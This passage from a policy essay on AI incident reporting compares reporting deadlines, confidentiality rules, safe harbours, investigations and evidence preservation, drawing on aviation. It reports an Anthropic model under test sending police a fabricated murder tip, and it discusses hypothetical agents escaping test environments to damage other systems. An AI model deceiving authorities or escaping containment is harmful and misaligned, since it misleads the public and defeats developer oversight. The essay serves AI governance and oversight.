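Researchers favour similar arrangements. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents shortly after discovering them and add details later. Arnold and Llerena would reserve the fastest deadlines for a small number of the most severe events. They would accept a simple notice, followed by the details, where writing a full report would distract engineers from stopping the harm. Reporting in stages removes much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. A 72-hour deadline is reasonable if the company only has to say what it knows so far, but 72 hours is rarely enough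 to explain why an AI agent misbehaved.

### When the clock starts

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. The notification went to a spam folder, and nobody investigated the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic published an account on 9 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

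Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 11 to make it public. If deadlines run from when a company discovers an event, 11 days meets California's normal deadline but far exceeds a 72-hour one. If they run from the event itself, Anthropic would have missed every deadline in the table. The state laws probably would not have covered the tip, since nobody was hurt, but the same problem could arise with a more serious event.

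In California, the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. In the EU, the deadline for high-risk systems runs from when a company knows of a possible serious incident and has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). These rules are fair to a company that could not have known about an incident. But a company can also meet every deadline by rarely checking its logs, and will have more to report if it checks them every day.

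Counting the deadline from the event would not fix this, because no company can report what it has not found. A better rule would require the report to give the dates of the event and its discovery, so that the regulator could see how long detection took. Arnold and Llerena wanted the same information about the Hugging Face break-in. The rule would also need to require companies to monitor tests and keep the logs. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. In the Philadelphia case, the police did not know they had received a false tip, so without Anthropic's logs it might never have been discovered.

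## Confidentiality, legal protection and what happens after a report

If an AI agent breaks out of its developer's test environment and reaches another company's systems, a candid report would explain how engineers set up the test, which safety filters they switched off and whether anyone noticed warning signs. Other developers could use the report to check their own tests. But a rival could also learn about an unreleased model from it, and a victim's lawyer or a prosecutor could use it to show that the developer had ignored a warning.

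Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers hesitate to report because they fear losing trade secrets, damaging their reputation and inviting lawsuits. Each also worries that reporting will expose it while its competitors stay silent. A duty to disclose safety test results could lead some developers to test less thoroughly. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so they probably knew these fears at first hand, but their employer also had an interest in the paper's conclusions.

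Proposals often conflate three questions: who knows the reporter's identity, who may read the report, and whether anyone can use it against the reporter in court or in an enforcement action. New York, for example, keeps reports from the public but can still give them to the state's attorney general.

The table compares New York's law, NASA's aviation system, Kolt and colleagues' proposal and a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents. It comes from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

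| System | Who knows the reporter's identity | Who may read the report | Legal protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | NASA, until it removes the name | NASA; the public sees a version without names | The aviation regulator waives fines for many accidental violations |
| New York's law | The state office that receives the report | That office and any government body it chooses | None in the reporting rules |
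| SAFE (draft) | SAFE | SAFE; in some cases the public gets a factual account within 30 days | No formal protection |
| Kolt and colleagues | The government; sometimes hidden from everyone else | The government, participating developers and independent experts | A safe harbour, if a law sets up the system |

### The reporter's identity

An engineer who reports an employer's failure may lose their job for it. Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons individuals don't report, and that some remain afraid even when the system is anonymous. This fear can also skew the reports that are made, because people may report harmless mistakes and leave out embarrassing ones.

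Anonymity works best for employees and outsiders who did not cause the incident. Its main drawback is that nobody can ask them follow-up questions. For example, a regulator that receives an anonymous tip that a model escaped from a laboratory can't ask the sender which model it was or when it happened.

Aviation reports to NASA are confidential at first and anonymous later. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name, which NASA returns without keeping a copy, according to a comparison by the AI company TinyFish. Until it returns the strip, NASA can contact the reporter with questions.

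Wei and Heim found little research on how to treat a reporter's identity, but the mandatory systems they examined were mostly open or confidential when organisations did the reporting. Dixon and Frase include the reporter's name in their standard form but let each scheme decide whether to record it.

Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Kolt and colleagues note that readers could sometimes infer the developer from the evaluations a report describes, and only a few companies train frontier models. They still propose removing the name from potentially damaging reports before other developers and outside experts see them, but giving the government the full version. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the government is the reader most likely to need to question the company.

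### Who may read the report

New York's *§ 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The office that receives a report may send it to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. From January 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

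California has a similar exemption. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see the contents of incident reports, but that the state may first remove what companies call trade secrets. The exemption also covers certain reports from employees, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

These rules protect companies from public embarrassment but do little to help others learn from incidents. New York's section has no procedure for sending reports to other developers, who could use them most. A yearly summary could arrive many months after an incident, and if only a handful of developers report, aggregating the cases may remove the details engineers need.

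Kolt and colleagues would decide who sees reported information by its subject. Details of a model's design, training and data would go only to the government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only to developers that contribute reports of their own, which gives companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the division is hard to apply, because a technique for making a model safer can also reveal how its developer trained it.

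Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a smaller arrangement of this kind. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe any, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has achieved.

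The forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to the government. That is probably true, but if regulators gave this concern too much weight, a company could tell its competitors about a dangerous failure and never tell the government.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes another weakness of members-only sharing. Many people who develop AI are not members, and they will repeat mistakes that members already understand. He proposes keeping "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

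Public bodies have a weaker case for secrecy than companies because they have no competitors. Shaffer Shane's plan for the UK therefore allows for publishing the failures of government algorithms.

### The aviation model

Accascina, a pilot, flew into restricted airspace near an airport by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and Accascina took "remain clear" as permission to enter. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on a busier day. Accascina reported it to NASA, which kept the report confidential, and received limited immunity from the aviation regulator.

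Wei and Heim conclude that the system works because NASA regularly warns pilots about hazards and has learned things that no other source revealed. The regulator also involved the aviation industry early in the design, which helped win the industry's trust.

Few companies joined the railway version of aviation's reporting scheme, and it may be the better guide to AI. The AI industry is fiercely competitive and secretive, and it lacks unions. Wei and Heim also point out that failures of general-purpose AI cross many industries, so a scheme would need far more participants than aviation's. The close cooperation between regulator and industry that helps in aviation could also give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

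A pilot can report to NASA without an airline's permission and gets personal protection in return, while the rail system needed companies to sign up first. An AI incident reporting system that relied on companies would probably face the same difficulty as rail, which is a reason to let engineers report directly as well.

SAFE will be an early test of whether companies will report embarrassing failures without legal protection. Under its draft rules, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would have to report an incident even if the agent had acted as though it were in a simulation. An executive at Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but agreeing with a draft is easier for a company than disclosing an embarrassing failure.

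SAFE also lacks an equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends neutral governance so that no single vendor controls the findings, and would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". Companies might find this reassuring, but the public has less reason to trust a system in which industry collects the reports, studies them and helps decide what to publish.

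### Safe harbours

Under New York's law, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The same penalties apply if it breaks its own published safety framework, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026). The sections on reporting and penalties do not prevent the attorney general from using an incident report to prove such a breach. Victims cannot sue under this law, but it does not rule out lawsuits under others, so reporting an incident may help a developer's opponents.

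GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest a law that protects companies from liability arising from their participation in incident reporting, as some environmental and financial rules already do. They would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a company could not gain protection by filing a misleading report.

The best-known figure in favour of legal protection comes from a survey of healthcare workers cited by Wei and Heim, in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. This shows that doctors worry about lawsuits, but it doesn't measure how many more reports they would file. A company may also decide differently from a doctor, since its lawyers will weigh the protection against the chance that nobody finds out about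 the incident.

Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. Missing records are a more serious problem than a missing report, because an investigator can sometimes reconstruct an unreported incident from good logs but can do little without them. Protecting only the report would not solve this problem, since a plaintiff could still demand the logs.

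The main objection is that a safe harbour can protect negligent developers. Suppose a developer's engineers warn that an agent can escape its test environment, but managers run the test anyway and the agent damages a hospital's computers. If a prompt report protected the company from all claims, the hospital would have to pay for the damage the managers' decision caused. Companies can already hide such failures in other ways. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

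Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, doubted that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after the failures of 2026. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course without a report, whereas anyone overseeing AI depends largely on what companies disclose. This dependence makes candid reports more valuable, but also makes it harder to catch a company that reports minor incidents and conceals serious ones.

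Aviation's own protection is limited. According to TinyFish's comparison, pilots must report within 10 days, and the waiver covers only unintentional violations, excluding crimes, accidents and repeat offenders.

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others in civil aviation to report listed safety events, and it protects those who do. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over accidental breaches that they learn about only from these reports, and employers may not punish staff for reporting. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

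A similar rule for AI could waive regulatory fines for accidental failures that a company reported promptly, while still letting victims claim compensation. In the hospital example, the company might not qualify for the waiver because its managers disregarded a warning, and the hospital could sue either way. But the European rule largely protects individual staff, whereas AI developers are companies that decide how much to spend on safety, and fear of penalties may be one reason they spend money on it. A pilot should therefore measure both whether companies report more and whether they become more careless.

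Outside researchers need a different kind of safe harbour, because those who find a flaw in a company's model may keep quiet for fear of legal action. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) offers legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. The objection about negligence hardly applies to these researchers, because they did not build the faulty system.

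### Investigations and evidence

The first report of an incident rarely explains its cause. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend an independent agency, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant AI incidents. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot regulate. Wei and Heim add that outside parties can join its investigations, and that access to the information gives them a reason to cooperate. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect.

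An AI agency would look for information that a company may not have when it reports. Dixon and Frase want the agency to examine how far users trusted and relied on the system, which safeguards failed and how many people the incident affected. It could also assess whether similar incidents had gone unnoticed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also wants investigations into root causes to produce lessons for several sectors, but it would have the government coordinate the response to a major incident first.

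GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its main evidence is that voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in 2026 produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

An investigator with legal powers could question the people who designed a test and demand the company's internal messages. The strongest reason to make investigations compulsory is that a company with something to hide is the least likely to agree to one.

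Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. SAFE would have members keep the instructions an agent received, a trace of its steps, the tools it used, and the permissions and credentials it held. The flight recorder that Dixon and Frase proposed may not require a new device, since Justin Boitano of Nvidia points out that the software running an agent already has access to everything the agent does.

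GovAI's proposal to list in law what developers must keep would also limit their freedom to avoid lawsuits by keeping fewer records. The duty would have to begin before anyone discovers an incident. The false murder tip sat in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, so a company that deleted its test logs after a month would have lost the evidence. Keeping everything would put privacy at risk, especially outside tests, where logs can contain users' private conversations. A law could require companies to keep test logs longer than logs of ordinary use.

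### Repairs and shared lessons

GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and would have someone check that they carry it out. Wei and Heim note that a company can often patch a security flaw in ordinary software, but an AI model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. An agent that escapes once in a thousand tests may behave perfectly in the next hundred, so a useful repair plan would include how many times the company will repeat the test and what failure rate it will accept.

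In established reporting systems, investigators analyse an incident, organisations make changes and someone monitors whether they work. According to Wei and Heim, AI has no agreed methods for investigating incidents or evaluating the changes that follow. A new agency would have to develop these methods while it handled its first cases.

The last step is to tell others. NASA publishes lessons from its reports in a bulletin called CALLBACK, which any pilot can read. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE could go further by publishing reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and recommended settings. Reusable tests are especially promising because another developer can run them on its own model without knowing whose model failed first, which can avoid part of the conflict over confidentiality. Some tests would also help attackers, so SAFE would have to give developers time to fix the problem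 before publishing those tests.

A flaw in one company's model may also exist in other companies' models, but people who find it often report it to only one developer. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone file a single report and sends it to everyone who needs to see it. At its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.
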